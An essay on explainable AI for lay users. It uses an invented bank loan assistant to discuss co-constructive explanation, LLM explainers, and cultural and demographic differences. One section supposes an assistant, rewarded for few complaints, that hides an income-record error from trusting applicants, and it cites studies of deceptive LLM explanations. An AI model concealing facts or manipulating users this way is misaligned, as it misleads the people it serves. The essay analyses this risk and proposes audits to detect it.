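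The exchange could have gone differently at almost any point. If the applicant had objected that their income was 2,500, explaining the bank's record would have been more urgent than explaining its rule. If the applicant had typed "ok" after every message, the assistant would have had very little basis for estimating their understanding, because "ok" can mean that someone has understood, has given up or is in a hurry.

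### Roles and expectations

The partners in an exchange have expectations before either speaks. The 2021 framework therefore treats the individual turns as part of a social practice, an established but flexible way of doing something together. It uses the linguist Miriam Morek's division of explaining into five jobs: establishing that a topic is relevant, settling what exactly needs explaining, working through the connections, closing the explanation, and moving on to other talk. The assistant's opening question helped with the first two jobs, which are missing from a printed refusal.

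People also expect the explainer to know more and to lead, and the explainee to show at some point that they have understood. These expectations put pressure on the explainee to claim understanding, though the pressure may be weaker when the explainer is a machine. In one study that the framework cites, students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

People have expectations of machines as well. In a pre-study for *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025), 28 people knew they were talking to a chatbot. One treated its long answers as unchangeable and never asked for shorter ones. Another blamed themselves for not knowing the topic afterwards, without considering that the chatbot might have explained it badly. A loan assistant should probably tell applicants at the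 start that they can interrupt, disagree or ask for a shorter answer.

### Report, questions or adaptive explainer

The designer of the loan website can offer a fixed report, let applicants choose questions, or build an assistant that checks what they understand and adapts to it. These designs differ mainly in who has to notice a gap in the applicant's understanding.

| Design | Who has to notice the gap | Typical failure |
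|---|---|---|
| Fixed report | The designer, in advance | The applicant has a gap that the designer did not expect. |
| Questions on demand | The applicant | The applicant does not know what to ask, or is mistaken without suspecting it. |
| Adaptive explainer | The system, during the exchange | The system misjudges the applicant, or takes up time with unnecessary checks. |

People seldom ask about things they believe they know, so the applicant who thought a longer term would hurt probably wouldn't have asked about it. A report could have corrected the mistake only if the designer had expected it. The assistant found it with one question, but the whole exchange took several minutes, so the report would be better for the clerk with a queue.

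A menu of questions can also influence what people look at. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared rule-based assistants with one that used a large language model. On average, people with the rule-based assistants consulted about 14 times the charts that show how the prediction changes with one feature, while those with the language model consulted them fewer than four times. The rule-based assistants offered explanations in a fixed order, which may account for much of the difference.

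According to Buhl, Wrede and colleagues' chapter *Adaptation* in *Social explainable AI* (2026), early systems mostly relied on fixed characteristics of the user, while more recent ones show some initial ability to adapt during an exchange.

Language models seem to make such systems much easier to build, because they can reply to anything an applicant types. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. First, the interface fixes the order of turns, with the user prompting and the model responding. Second, both partners in a proper conversation come to believe that they have understood each other and revise this belief as new evidence appears, but a language model may not do this. Outside controlled settings, people also often reword a request until the output matches what they had in mind. An applicant who uses the assistant this way will give it little to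 monitor.

### Letting people choose their questions

An early experiment supports answering users' questions on demand. For *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, researchers at Bielefeld University recruited 200 people in April 2024 and had them learn how a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group received a report with all the explanations at once, while the other clicked on questions in a list and saw the answers in a chat window. Both groups had access to the same explanations, including feature weights from LIME, counterfactuals and the effect of changing a single feature.

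Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people without help, which measured their intuition. They then studied ten cases with explanations, and after each one they predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted how the model would classify the first ten people.

The groups started with similar intuition, but the group that chose its questions predicted the model better at the end (p = 0.004). Based on the published test statistic, a random member of this group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, a moderate advantage. The groups did not differ in their predictions during the learning phase or in how well they thought they understood the model.

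The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. The researchers excluded people who were inattentive or unusually fast, and those who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random variable that the explanations always presented as the least important. Anyone who relied on it had presumably learned little from the explanations, so this filter removed some of the failures that the experiment should have counted. The remaining groups were almost equal in size (54 and 53), which makes a serious bias less likely but does not rule it out.

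It is also unclear what made the interactive version better. Participants who asked more questions about individual features understood the model better (r = 0.51), and the best performers typically began by asking which features mattered most. But the participants who asked more may have done so because they were keener. The best performers made particular use of explanations of what happens when one feature changes, yet both the best and worst performers rated these the least useful. Designers who go by people's preferences might therefore remove explanations that help.

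The system did not monitor the participant's understanding or adapt its answers to it. The experiment is therefore evidence for giving people control over what they read, which is only part of co-construction.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable advantage in free conversation over a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model that predicted hourly bike rentals, with charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some participants could question an assistant based on an OpenAI language model, and the others had the fixed page. After the researchers removed the help, participants correctly answered an average of about 48% of the questions about the model, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants had made only modest use of the help, and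 a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

### A language model with instructions to co-construct

Fichtel and colleagues tested an explainer that was supposed to monitor and scaffold. Each participant learned about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. In the base setting, they instructed the model in a single sentence to act as the explainer. In the enhanced setting, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to apply both without saying so.

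Participants chatted for up to 15 minutes. The researchers then tested their comprehension with 14 statements to judge as correct or incorrect, and their enabledness with five multiple-choice questions. For one question about sleep, for example, participants read a description of someone's brain waves and chose the state the person was probably in. Of the 300 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded 23 for not following the instructions, for instance by chatting about something else, which left 277.

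| Average result | Base prompt | Co-constructive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Self-rated comprehension before and after (1 to 5) | 2.4, then 3.7 | 2.5, then 3.8 |
| Messages sent by the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of the model as co-constructive (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences between the prompts. With the longer instructions, the model asked more about what participants already knew and gave shorter answers, and participants contributed more information. But on average, the participants did no better in the tests.

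The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of the effects the study could have missed. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the longer prompt runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 3 better for comprehension, and from about 3 worse to 8 better for enabledness. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a modest gain in enabledness is possible.

The scores are also weak evidence of how much anyone learned. Participants who guessed whether each statement was correct would score about 50%, so 75% is less impressive than it looks. Fichtel and colleagues did not test objective understanding before the conversation because they feared that the questions would influence what participants learned.

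Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the averages hide a benefit for some people. With the co-constructive prompt, fewer participants got 10 of the 14 statements right, and more scored higher or lower. If this pattern is real, the prompt helped some participants and confused others. However, the standard deviation of the comprehension scores rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 percentage points, and a change that small could easily arise by chance in groups of about 140. They report a similar trend for enabledness, but its standard deviation fell from 23.8 to 21.9. The wider spread in comprehension scores is worth testing in another experiment, but it is not yet strong enough evidence to guide design.

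There is even less evidence on scaffolding. Fichtel and colleagues examined whether the model used simpler language after a participant signalled that they did not understand. Their software found such signals in only 14 of the 139 conversations with the co-constructive prompt. On a common measure of reading difficulty, the model's explanations became about 15% easier for sleep and 14% easier for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto, with large variation within each topic. Fichtel and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler language is only one way to help. In the loan exchange, the assistant helped by setting a short calculation, which is not necessarily easier to read than the rule.

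Participants who explained more themselves tended to have better objective comprehension, although the correlation was weak (τ = 0.16). This agrees with older research in which explaining something to oneself improved understanding. It suggests that applicants may understand more if an assistant asks them to work out an instalment than if it works it out for them.

### Evidence from newer models

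Llama 3.1 is much less capable than the models of late 2026, and a newer model might be much better at detecting what a person has misunderstood. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model yet, though several papers from 2026 address parts of the question.

TalkToModel is an older system that lets people question a predictive model in ordinary language. *SimXAI* (2026) replaced its dialogue component with one based on a large language model, and 30 participants rated the interaction more highly and did better at their task. The underlying explanations stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the quality of the conversation.

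*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) studies conversations that people had for their own purposes, and distinguishes replies that encourage the user to take part from those that only deliver what the user asked for. The odds that the user contributed something constructive were about 1.4 to 2.1 times as high in conversations with at least one encouraging reply as in those with none, depending on the kind of task. The encouragement may not have caused the difference, because someone who wants to learn may contribute more and also draw more encouragement from the model.

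*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that fitting an explanation to the individual can work. Its 122 participants read explanations of recommendations, and the experiment compared four ways of organising the explanations. Participants answered 86.5% of the comprehension questions correctly when the organisation followed patterns in their own earlier interpretations, compared with 63.9% to 73.0% for the other three. The advantage was even larger for questions that required participants to integrate information. The system adapted before each explanation and not during it, so this is closer to the advance personalisation that is insufficient under the 2021 framework. But its effect on objective comprehension was much larger than any that Fichtel and colleagues found.

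A November 2026 study shows how easily a model can make people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can process images and text, to read charts produced by common XAI methods and write an explanation of each. The charts came from seven scenarios, including credit risk and defective circuit boards, and 128 participants saw them both with and without the text. With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

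Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the charts, and they mention that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding. The prompt also asked the model to conclude with how the chart helps real users and to include relevant improvements in accuracy, so participants looking at the circuit board read that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This gives even someone who still finds the chart puzzling a reason to trust the prediction.

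A separate group of 63 people reported similar gains from texts by the older GPT-4o. All the texts were fixed, so the study tested a better-written report rather than an exchange. It gives the bank a reason to add plain language to its charts, but also to check what applicants learn from it.

### Failure of the theory or of the explainer

The disappointing averages in the study by Fichtel and colleagues do not refute co-construction. The theory predicts better understanding when the explainer correctly estimates what the explainee understands and adjusts its help accordingly. The experiment varied the model's instructions, but the model followed them inconsistently. It may have estimated participants' understanding incorrectly, or estimated it correctly and then adjusted its help poorly, and Fichtel and colleagues could not tell which. The typed chat was another obstacle because it gave the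 model no access to tone of voice or facial expression. Rohlfing and colleagues count multimodality, the use of several such channels, among the defining characteristics of social XAI.

If supporters can use this defence to attribute every negative result to poor monitoring or scaffolding, no experiment can count against the theory. They need to say in advance how to tell whether an explainer has done both properly.

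The loan assistant could provide such a test. After each of the applicant's messages, it would predict how the applicant will answer a short question and then ask that question. The share of correct predictions would measure how well it monitors the applicant. Raters who do not know the outcome could measure its scaffolding by judging whether its next message addressed the applicant's actual mistake. A control group would receive the same number of questions and hints, but taken from another applicant's conversation, so the help would often come at the wrong moment. If an assistant scored well on both measures but its applicants understood no more than the control group, that would be evidence against the theory. The control group is needed because answering questions can help people learn even when nobody adapts to their answers.

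Earlier studies of interactive and adaptive explanations found mixed results. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* cites work in which interactive explanations improved objective understanding but took longer and left people less satisfied. It also cites a study with a robot in which adaptive explanations did not consistently lead to better understanding than non-adaptive ones.

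The bank can build its assistant before the theory is settled. A prompt alone seems too unreliable, but the bank can program the most important checks itself. The assistant could ask every applicant whether a longer term helps, and ordinary software could verify any instalment the applicant calculates. The language model would then only have to phrase the questions and interpret unexpected replies. This works because the bank's rule is simple. With a credit model that has hundreds of features, the designer would struggle even to list the likely misunderstandings.

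### Adaptive explainers that mislead

An explainer that tracks what someone has understood can also predict what they are likely to overlook. Suppose the bank has recorded an applicant's income as 2,000 when it is really 2,500, and has trained its assistant to keep complaints low. The assistant might learn to offer trusting applicants a loan of 9,600 straight away and to show the recorded income only to those who sound suspicious. This could happen without the assistant saying anything false or anyone at the bank planning it.

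*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes unintentional deception, which arises from the limits of a method or from human biases, from intentional deception through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. The assistant conceals something, but nobody intended it to, so its behavior doesn't fit neatly into either category.

*The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI* (Alpsancar and Klenk, 2026), a chapter of *Social explainable AI*, discusses several philosophical theories of manipulation. Some tie it to intention or to hidden influence. On the indifference account, influence is manipulative if the influencer does not care whether it gives people good reasons. The bank would then be manipulating its applicants even though it told no lies. This account is probably the most useful for a designer because it draws attention to what the bank rewards the assistant for.

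Alpsancar and Klenk argue that social XAI can be more persuasive than other explanations because interaction and human-like behaviour make the system appear trustworthy, whether or not its explanations are adequate. The evidence so far concerns explanations in general. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher et al., 2025) showed in a user study that XAI explanations can deceive. Neither result shows that adapting to the listener makes deception more effective, though it would be surprising if it never did.

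Alpsancar and Klenk also see an opportunity in adaptivity, because a skilled user can press an adaptive system until it gives a relevant and adequate explanation, especially if the user has what they call "healthy distrust". Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust can be justified when the social context gives people good reason to believe a system is used against their interests. A distrustful applicant would ask which income the bank had used, and the assistant would have to answer.

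This reply works for applicants who already know what to ask. Alpsancar and Klenk concede that it demands a high level of skill and conflicts with the promise that AI saves effort. Truss and colleagues found that the model's texts raised trust most among participants who had used XAI tools least often, so explanations may most reassure the people least able to check them.

The bank can reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant may adapt. Before the conversation begins, every applicant should see the rule, the recorded income, the date of that record and how to object. The assistant could vary the order, the wording and the amount of practice, but could not withhold these facts. The bank should also judge the assistant by what applicants can do afterwards, and never by how many accept an offer or do not complain.

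An auditor could test the result by having the assistant talk to simulated applicants with the same error in their records, some trusting and others suspicious. If the suspicious applicants discover the error more often, the assistant is giving people less information because they trust it.

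## Allowing for group membership

A designer might start from what researchers have learned about the groups an applicant belongs to. A fixed page has to be finished before anyone reads it, and even an assistant that can find out what an applicant knows by talking with them needs somewhere to start. Buschmeier and colleagues think explainers have to consider these groups, because group membership "determines what is relevant and what is not". They use the phrase first when discussing how gender, class, race, age and socioeconomic status affect people's understanding of new technology, and again when asking explainers to allow for inequalities between groups. They therefore use it to support both a claim about how people think and a demand for fairness, which may call for quite different changes to a loan website.

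### Psychoanalysis in the French press

The phrase comes from the social psychologist Nicole Kronberger's 2015 chapter on scientific knowledge and its publics in the *Cambridge Handbook of Social Representations*, edited by Sammut, Andreouli and colleagues. A social representation is a set of ideas, images and practices that members of a group use to make sense of something and talk about it. Serge Moscovici introduced the concept in 1961 in a study of how psychoanalysis spread in France. He wanted to know what happens to a scientific theory when the general public takes it up.

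As de Rosa (2011) recounts, Moscovici analysed the French press at a time of strong antagonism between Catholic and communist world views. Communist publications treated psychoanalysis as incompatible with their outlook and encouraged hostile stereotypes of it. Catholic publications accepted parts of it, within limits set by the Church's teaching. Publications for urban liberals mostly just informed their readers about it. Communist readers learned to judge the theory by which side it served, while Catholic readers learned to consider how much of it was compatible with their faith.

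Moscovici also described two ways people make the unfamiliar familiar. They anchor it by connecting it to something they know, and they objectify it by turning an abstract idea into something almost concrete. For example, one applicant might anchor a credit score in school marks and take a low score as a judgment of their character. Another might objectify the score by picturing a file with their name on it. People often have to form an opinion before they know the details, so both applicants may have decided what the refusal means before they reach the bank's explanation.

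This research makes it plausible that groups pick out different aspects of the same thing, but "determines" is too strong. Readers need not share a publication's editorial line. Psychoanalysis also touched on religion and politics much more directly than a limit on monthly instalments does. People also belong to several groups at once, so a Catholic trade unionist in 1955 might have heard conflicting accounts of psychoanalysis and had to choose between them. Buschmeier and colleagues paraphrase Kronberger more cautiously, writing that goals or relationships "may be different" for different groups. A designer can work with this weaker claim, but needs to know what differs between the groups.

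### Four ways a group can matter

Groups can differ in what their members already know, what kind of explanation they are used to, what they want, and how institutions treat them. The table gives an example of each difference for the invented bank, which accepts instalments of up to 20% of net monthly income.

| How the group matters | Example | Design response |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | People who have never had a payslip may not know what "net income" means. | Define the term where it appears, and check with a short question. |
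| Explanatory habits | Some people expect an explanation to mention rules and circumstances, others what the decision-maker thought. | State the rule and the circumstances it applies to, and avoid phrases like "the system thinks". |
| Goals | A seasonal worker may want to know when to apply, and a salaried employee how much to ask for. | Ask what the applicant wants to decide, and begin with that. |
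| Treatment or access | A blind applicant's screen reader cannot read a chart, or clerks ask one group for more documents than another. | Provide the information in another form, and report unequal treatment to someone who can stop it. |

The seasonal worker illustrates what is right about Kronberger's phrase. Suppose this applicant earns 3,000 a month for half the year and 1,000 a month for the other half, and asks to borrow 12,000 over 24 months, in monthly instalments of 500. If the bank uses the income from a summer month, the limit is 600 and it approves the loan. If it uses a winter month, the limit is 200 and it refuses. The most relevant fact about the refusal is therefore which month the bank used. The choice of month makes no difference to an employee who earns 2,000 every month, because the limit is always 400.

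However, the month matters because the applicant's income fluctuates, and occupation is only a clue to that. A salesperson on commission may need the same information, while a seasonal worker with a steady second job may not. The website can ask all applicants whether their income varies from month to month. It can often ask about their knowledge or goals too, instead of guessing these from their group.

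This does not work when an institution treats people differently because of the group itself. If clerks ask women for more documents than men, asking applicants about their income or goals will not reveal it. Someone has to compare how the clerks treat women and men, which requires knowing the applicants' gender. A designer therefore has much more reason to collect data about groups for the fourth kind of difference than for the first three.

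The same difficulty can have any of these causes. Suppose applicants who speak another language at home seldom find a loan that the bank would approve. If they succeed once the page defines its terms, they lacked knowledge. If new wording with the same facts helps, the original explanation may not have suited their habits. They may also be able to find suitable loans but want something else, such as a correction to their records. If they understand the page but can't get an appointment with anyone who speaks their language, rewriting the page will not help.

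### People with and without an AI background

In *The Who in XAI*, first circulated in 2021, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared people who had studied AI with people who had not. Participants watched three robots perform the same task. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced its actions, and the third displayed numbers from its calculations. Participants rated how intelligent and understandable each robot seemed, among other qualities, and explained their ratings.

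Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. People with an AI background thought they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, although nothing on the screen explained what the numbers meant. People without that background tended to take numbers they could not understand as a sign of intelligence. Each group also used some of the explanations in ways the designers had not intended.

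This is a reason for a bank not to print an unexplained score beside a refusal. Its analysts might read too much into the score, and its customers might assume that a decision with a number attached must be right. Removing the score, or explaining what follows from it, would help both groups, so the designer would not need to know which group a reader belongs to.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI knowledge, because the groups probably also differed in age, education and experience of such studies. The people with an AI background were students, while the others came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results also concern how people perceived the robots, so they show that people's backgrounds can affect what they think an explanation offers, but not which group would have predicted the robots' behaviour better.

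### Age, gender and personality

More recent evidence suggests that many differences between people matter little. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits were related to how people used, understood and trusted an AI system. Their 149 participants played moderators at a social media company whose new system flagged toxic comments. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the system. In one example, an insult had a weight of 0.83, and no other word had more than 0.03.

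Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as possible, and they could correct the system's labels and word weights. They then answered 12 questions about how the system worked, for a maximum of 15 points. Only age and openness (curiosity and receptiveness to new ideas) were related to these scores. Older participants and more open ones understood the system less well. The eight characteristics together predicted very little about how engaged participants were, how much they trusted the system or how well they thought they understood it.

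The relation with age was modest. Scores were about 0.06 points lower for each additional year of age, which amounts to a little under two points over 30 years. Based on the published correlation, the older of two randomly chosen participants would have the lower score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A designer who used age to decide who needed a simpler explanation would therefore misjudge many people.

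The difference between men and women was not significant. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 points lower for men to 1 point higher on the 15-point scale, so any average difference in this task was probably small.

The finding on openness is less trustworthy. Nimmo and colleagues measured personality with a ten-item questionnaire that can be less reliable for openness than for the other traits. They were surprised that more open participants seemed to trust the system less, and they suspect that the questionnaire may have measured something other than openness. If so, the link between openness and understanding is also in doubt. Their finding on AI experience is limited too, because about 95% of participants rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale that went up to 10. It therefore does not conflict with *The Who in XAI*, which compared people whose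 experience differed much more.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different. But they recruited only fluent English speakers in countries where most people speak English. They did not test culture, first language, education, class, race or disability, several of which are group memberships that concern Buschmeier and colleagues. Nimmo and colleagues mention other characteristics that may matter, such as the ability to read graphs and how much someone enjoys mental effort. They also cite a study by Takami and others in which explanations based on personality made an e-learning recommender more effective. In their own experiment they gave everyone the same explanation, so they could learn who understood it but not whether a different one would have helped the older participants.

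### Culture and habits of explanation

Culture is the most discussed of the characteristics that Nimmo and colleagues left out. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) argue that many explanations for lay users follow a Western habit of citing something inside the system, often in mental terms, as when a learning program tells a student that it "thinks" an exercise matches the student's level. Researchers have defended this style by arguing that people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires and expect the same from machines. One source of this defence is De Graaf and Malle's work, which Miller relied on to apply research on human explanation to AI.

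In studies that Peters and Carman review, participants from the United States tended to explain behaviour by a person's attitudes, character or beliefs, while participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned social norms, the difficulty of a task or economic circumstances. Asked why a nurse is helping a patient, for example, someone who favours the first kind of explanation might mention her kindness, while someone who favours the second might say that it is her job. Psychologists often link the first pattern to individualist cultures, where people tend to see the self as independent of others, and the second to collectivist cultures, where people tend to see the self as connected to others.

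Other findings bear on the form and length of an explanation:

- Korean participants wanted more contextual information than American ones when explaining behaviour.
- Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones.
- East Asian participants tended to group objects by similarity and Western participants by rules, which might affect whether people prefer explanations based on similar cases or on a general rule.
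- Participants from East Asia preferred indirect advice, such as "Drinking water may alleviate headaches", while Western participants preferred "Drink water."

The Malaysian result complicates Miller's conclusion that people expect one or two selected causes rather than the complete set. Peters and Carman quote this conclusion as an example of generalizing about people without specifying which people. Miller's conclusion may still hold for most people in most places, but a designer in Malaysia has some reason to test a longer explanation.

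It is uncertain whether these findings apply to AI. Most of the studies concern how people explain human behaviour, and someone who attributes a neighbour's actions to social obligations may still want to know which features influenced a computer's prediction. Peters and Carman also use "internalist" both for mental language, such as "the classifier thinks", and for any account of the factors inside a model, such as a list of feature weights. Only the mental language closely resembles the explanations that psychologists studied. A feature weight for income refers to the applicant's economic circumstances, which would count as an external cause if a person had made the decision.

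Peters and Carman acknowledge that they lack data on whether people from different cultures would respond differently to the two kinds of AI explanation. They rewrite several existing explanations so that researchers could test this. For instance, they replace "The classifier thinks so" with a statement that the classification rules specify this output. By this standard, the bank's explanation is already externalist because it cites a rule and the applicant's circumstances.

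The bank could test the wording by telling some applicants that the system thinks an instalment of 500 is too high for an income of 2,000, and telling others that the instalment is too high under the bank's rule. Both versions would contain the same figures. The bank could run the test in several countries. It should measure whether applicants can then find a loan that would pass, because people may prefer a familiar style without learning more from it.

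### Whom researchers have tested

XAI researchers were poorly placed to notice any cultural differences in explanatory needs. In July 2022, Peters and Carman searched three databases for studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI decisions, and analysed 206 of those they found. They sorted the studies by the countries or regions participants came from, using the common label "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

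| Participants' background | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Not reported | 99 |
| Only Western | 87 |
| Western and non-Western | 11 |
| Only non-Western | 9 |

The 87 studies that tested only Western participants make up 81% of the 107 that reported where their participants came from, but only 42% of all 206. If every study that did not report this also tested only Western participants, the share would be 90%. The true figure could be anywhere between 42% and 90%, though there is no obvious reason to expect the unreported samples to be much more diverse than the others. The United States appeared in 53 studies, the United Kingdom in 13, Germany in 12, China in 5 and India in 4.

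Testing one population is reasonable if researchers limit their conclusions to it. Peters and Carman found that 75 of the 107 studies contained at least one conclusion about users, people or humans in general, and that 63 of these 75 had only Western participants. The studies with broad conclusions did not have noticeably more diverse samples than those with narrow conclusions. Peters and Carman found no sign in 193 of the 206 studies that the researchers had considered whether culture might limit their results.

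The count of broad conclusions partly reflects writing style. A study counted if it contained at least one broad sentence, and some of the corrections that Peters and Carman suggest only change a verb to the past tense, so that "users understand" becomes "users understood". Some researchers may have written in the present tense out of habit, without meaning to generalize to everyone. Five of the nine studies with only non-Western participants also drew broad conclusions, so the practice is not limited to researchers who study Westerners.

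The lack of relevant experiments is more serious than the wording. Of the 206 studies, 183 focused on explanations of a model's internal workings, only seven considered explanations that mention things like social rules, context or social functions, and none compared how people responded to the two kinds. Peters and Carman also examined 34 reviews of the field. Of these, 28 did not mention that culture might affect what people need from an explanation, and 32 did not comment on the predominance of Western participants.

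These counts cover research up to mid-2022, before chatbots based on large language models made AI explanations an everyday experience in many countries. Peters and Carman included only publications in English and note that they may have missed relevant work in Chinese. Country is also a rough proxy for culture, because some people are migrants and people who live in the same place can differ culturally.

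### Stereotypes and sensitive data

A designer who applied these findings directly might give applicants with Korean names more context and applicants over 60 a simpler page. One objection is that this treats people as if they all matched their group's average. Peters and Carman raise it against their own categories, warning that dividing cultures into individualist and collectivist can homogenise and stereotype users. An economist from Seoul who has worked in London for twenty years could reasonably resent a page written for "Koreans", particularly if the bank had guessed her background from her name and gave her no way to correct it.

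Accuracy is also a problem, because even a real average difference between groups may be a poor guide to any one person, as the 58% figure for age shows. If the bank gave older applicants a page without the calculator, it would take the tool away from many people who could use it well. Such tailoring does the most harm when it removes information, because the applicant may never learn that a fuller version exists.

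Tailoring by group also requires data that people may not want a bank to have. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to information about ethnic origin, religion and health, and an applicant who has just been refused a loan may well suspect that the bank used it in the decision. Nimmo and colleagues add that researchers may study characteristics like age and gender partly because recruitment platforms supply them, an attitude they describe as "we have the data so might as well use it". A bank faces the same temptation to use customers' dates of birth because it already has them on file.

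These are strong objections to guessing someone's needs from their group membership, but they do not justify ignoring groups altogether, because a single page for everyone also reflects assumptions about its readers. A page tested only on salaried, sighted, native speakers may suit them but cause problems for others that nobody has noticed. For example, it may not work with a screen reader, and avoiding generalisations about blind people does not help an applicant who needs one.

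Designers can avoid this problem by using group information when developing and checking the page, and individual information when someone reads it. Study participants can agree to give their background, and researchers can store it separately from any loan decision. Peters and Carman recommend asking about nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and the relevant cultural values, then calculating which of these best predicts people's responses. This avoids assuming that nationality is what matters. But the answers will be strongly correlated, so a small study could easily pick the wrong one as the best predictor, and a designer should wait for a second study before relying on it.

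### Asking, offering choices and finding varied testers

Asking the applicant is the simplest alternative to guessing. The website could ask whether the applicant's income varies and whether they want to apply again or dispute the decision. Nimmo and colleagues point out that a long questionnaire is worthwhile only if people will use a system repeatedly, so a loan page should probably ask only one or two questions. Each answer should change what the page shows next.

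Questions about facts and goals work better than questions about understanding. In Nimmo and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.01). Asking the applicant to pick out the net income on a sample payslip would therefore be more useful than asking "Do you know what net income means?" A further limit, identified by Buschmeier and colleagues, is that people rely on implicit knowledge and shared meanings they are usually unaware of. An applicant who sees a credit score as a kind of school mark is unlikely to say so, because it does not feel like an assumption.

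Offering choices requires even less information about the applicant. The bank can offer the page in several languages, as text, audio or a chart, and with either the rule or some examples first. A blind applicant can then choose audio without disclosing a disability, and someone who is driving or finds long texts tiring can choose it too. But people choose what they like, which may not be what helps them most. Many will also keep whatever appears first, so the designer still has to select a good default.

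Varied testers can reveal problems that the designer has not thought of, such as confusion about which month's income the bank used, while neither approach above can. Suppose seasonal workers make up 5% of applicants, and a third of them would be confused by this part of the page. If the designer tests the page on 20 randomly chosen applicants, the chance that at least one is a confused seasonal worker is about 29%. If the designer tests it on five seasonal workers instead, the chance that at least one is confused is about 87%. A small, deliberately chosen sample can therefore find problems that a larger random one would probably miss, although it can't show how common they are.

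Choosing the right platform is not enough to recruit such people. Peters and Carman recommend Prolific or LabintheWild, a site created to reach more diverse participants, over Mechanical Turk. They cite research that found about 80% of Mechanical Turk workers were in the United States. Nimmo and colleagues used Prolific but reasonably limited their study to English-speaking countries, because participants had to judge offensive language in English. Online recruitment also excludes people without a computer, who may be among those least able to use a loan website. To include them, the bank would have to run tests in its branches or through community organisations, and pay for interpreters where necessary.

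Testers usually see a page after most decisions about it have been made. Designing it with the people concerned involves them earlier, when a seasonal worker could still object to the use of a single month's income as well as to how the page describes it. The bank could then average income over a year. The applicant who earns 3,000 in summer and 1,000 in winter would have a limit of 400 in every month, and the page would no longer need to explain why the answer depends on the season. But the applicant could no longer borrow 12,000 over 24 months by applying in summer. Some seasonal workers might therefore prefer the old rule with a clearer explanation, so the designer would need to ask more than one of them.

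## Fitting explanations to organisations and unequal power

The designer of the loan website could not introduce a yearly average even if every seasonal worker preferred one. Someone else at the bank sets the lending rule, another employee maintains the software that applies it, and a clerk has to defend the result at the counter. A well-written page may still fail because of what these people know, what they tell one another and who has the power to change a decision.

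### Looking beyond the model

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, ask whether the "ability" in explainability lies in the model, in the person interpreting it, or in both. They also consider a middle ground in which meaning arises as person and machine interact. They leave the question open, but want researchers to doubt that explainability is mainly a problem of the model.

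Experiments with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road, suggest that explainability can't depend only on the person receiving the explanation. Researchers trained a neural network on what people said while playing the game. The network then gave reasons, in the style of a human player, for the moves of a program playing Frogger. The program considered only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog. One version of the network had the same narrow view, while another could use the whole screen. Viewers tended to prefer the second version's more detailed reasons, although these could mention things that had played no part in the program's move. Judging explainability only by people's reactions would therefore favour the less accurate version.

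To question a field's assumptions, Ehsan and Riedl recommend critical technical practice, a method from the AI researcher Phil Agre. It has four steps:

1. Identify the core assumptions and metaphors of the field.
2. Notice what people neglect when they work within them.
3. Bring the neglected matter to the centre.
4. Build technology that embodies it.

The designer of the loan website might find that it is built on the assumption that refusals are correct and that explanations should help applicants accept them. This neglects applicants who have good reason to object. To put them at the centre, the designer could add a button labelled "This figure is wrong" beside the recorded income and arrange for someone to respond.

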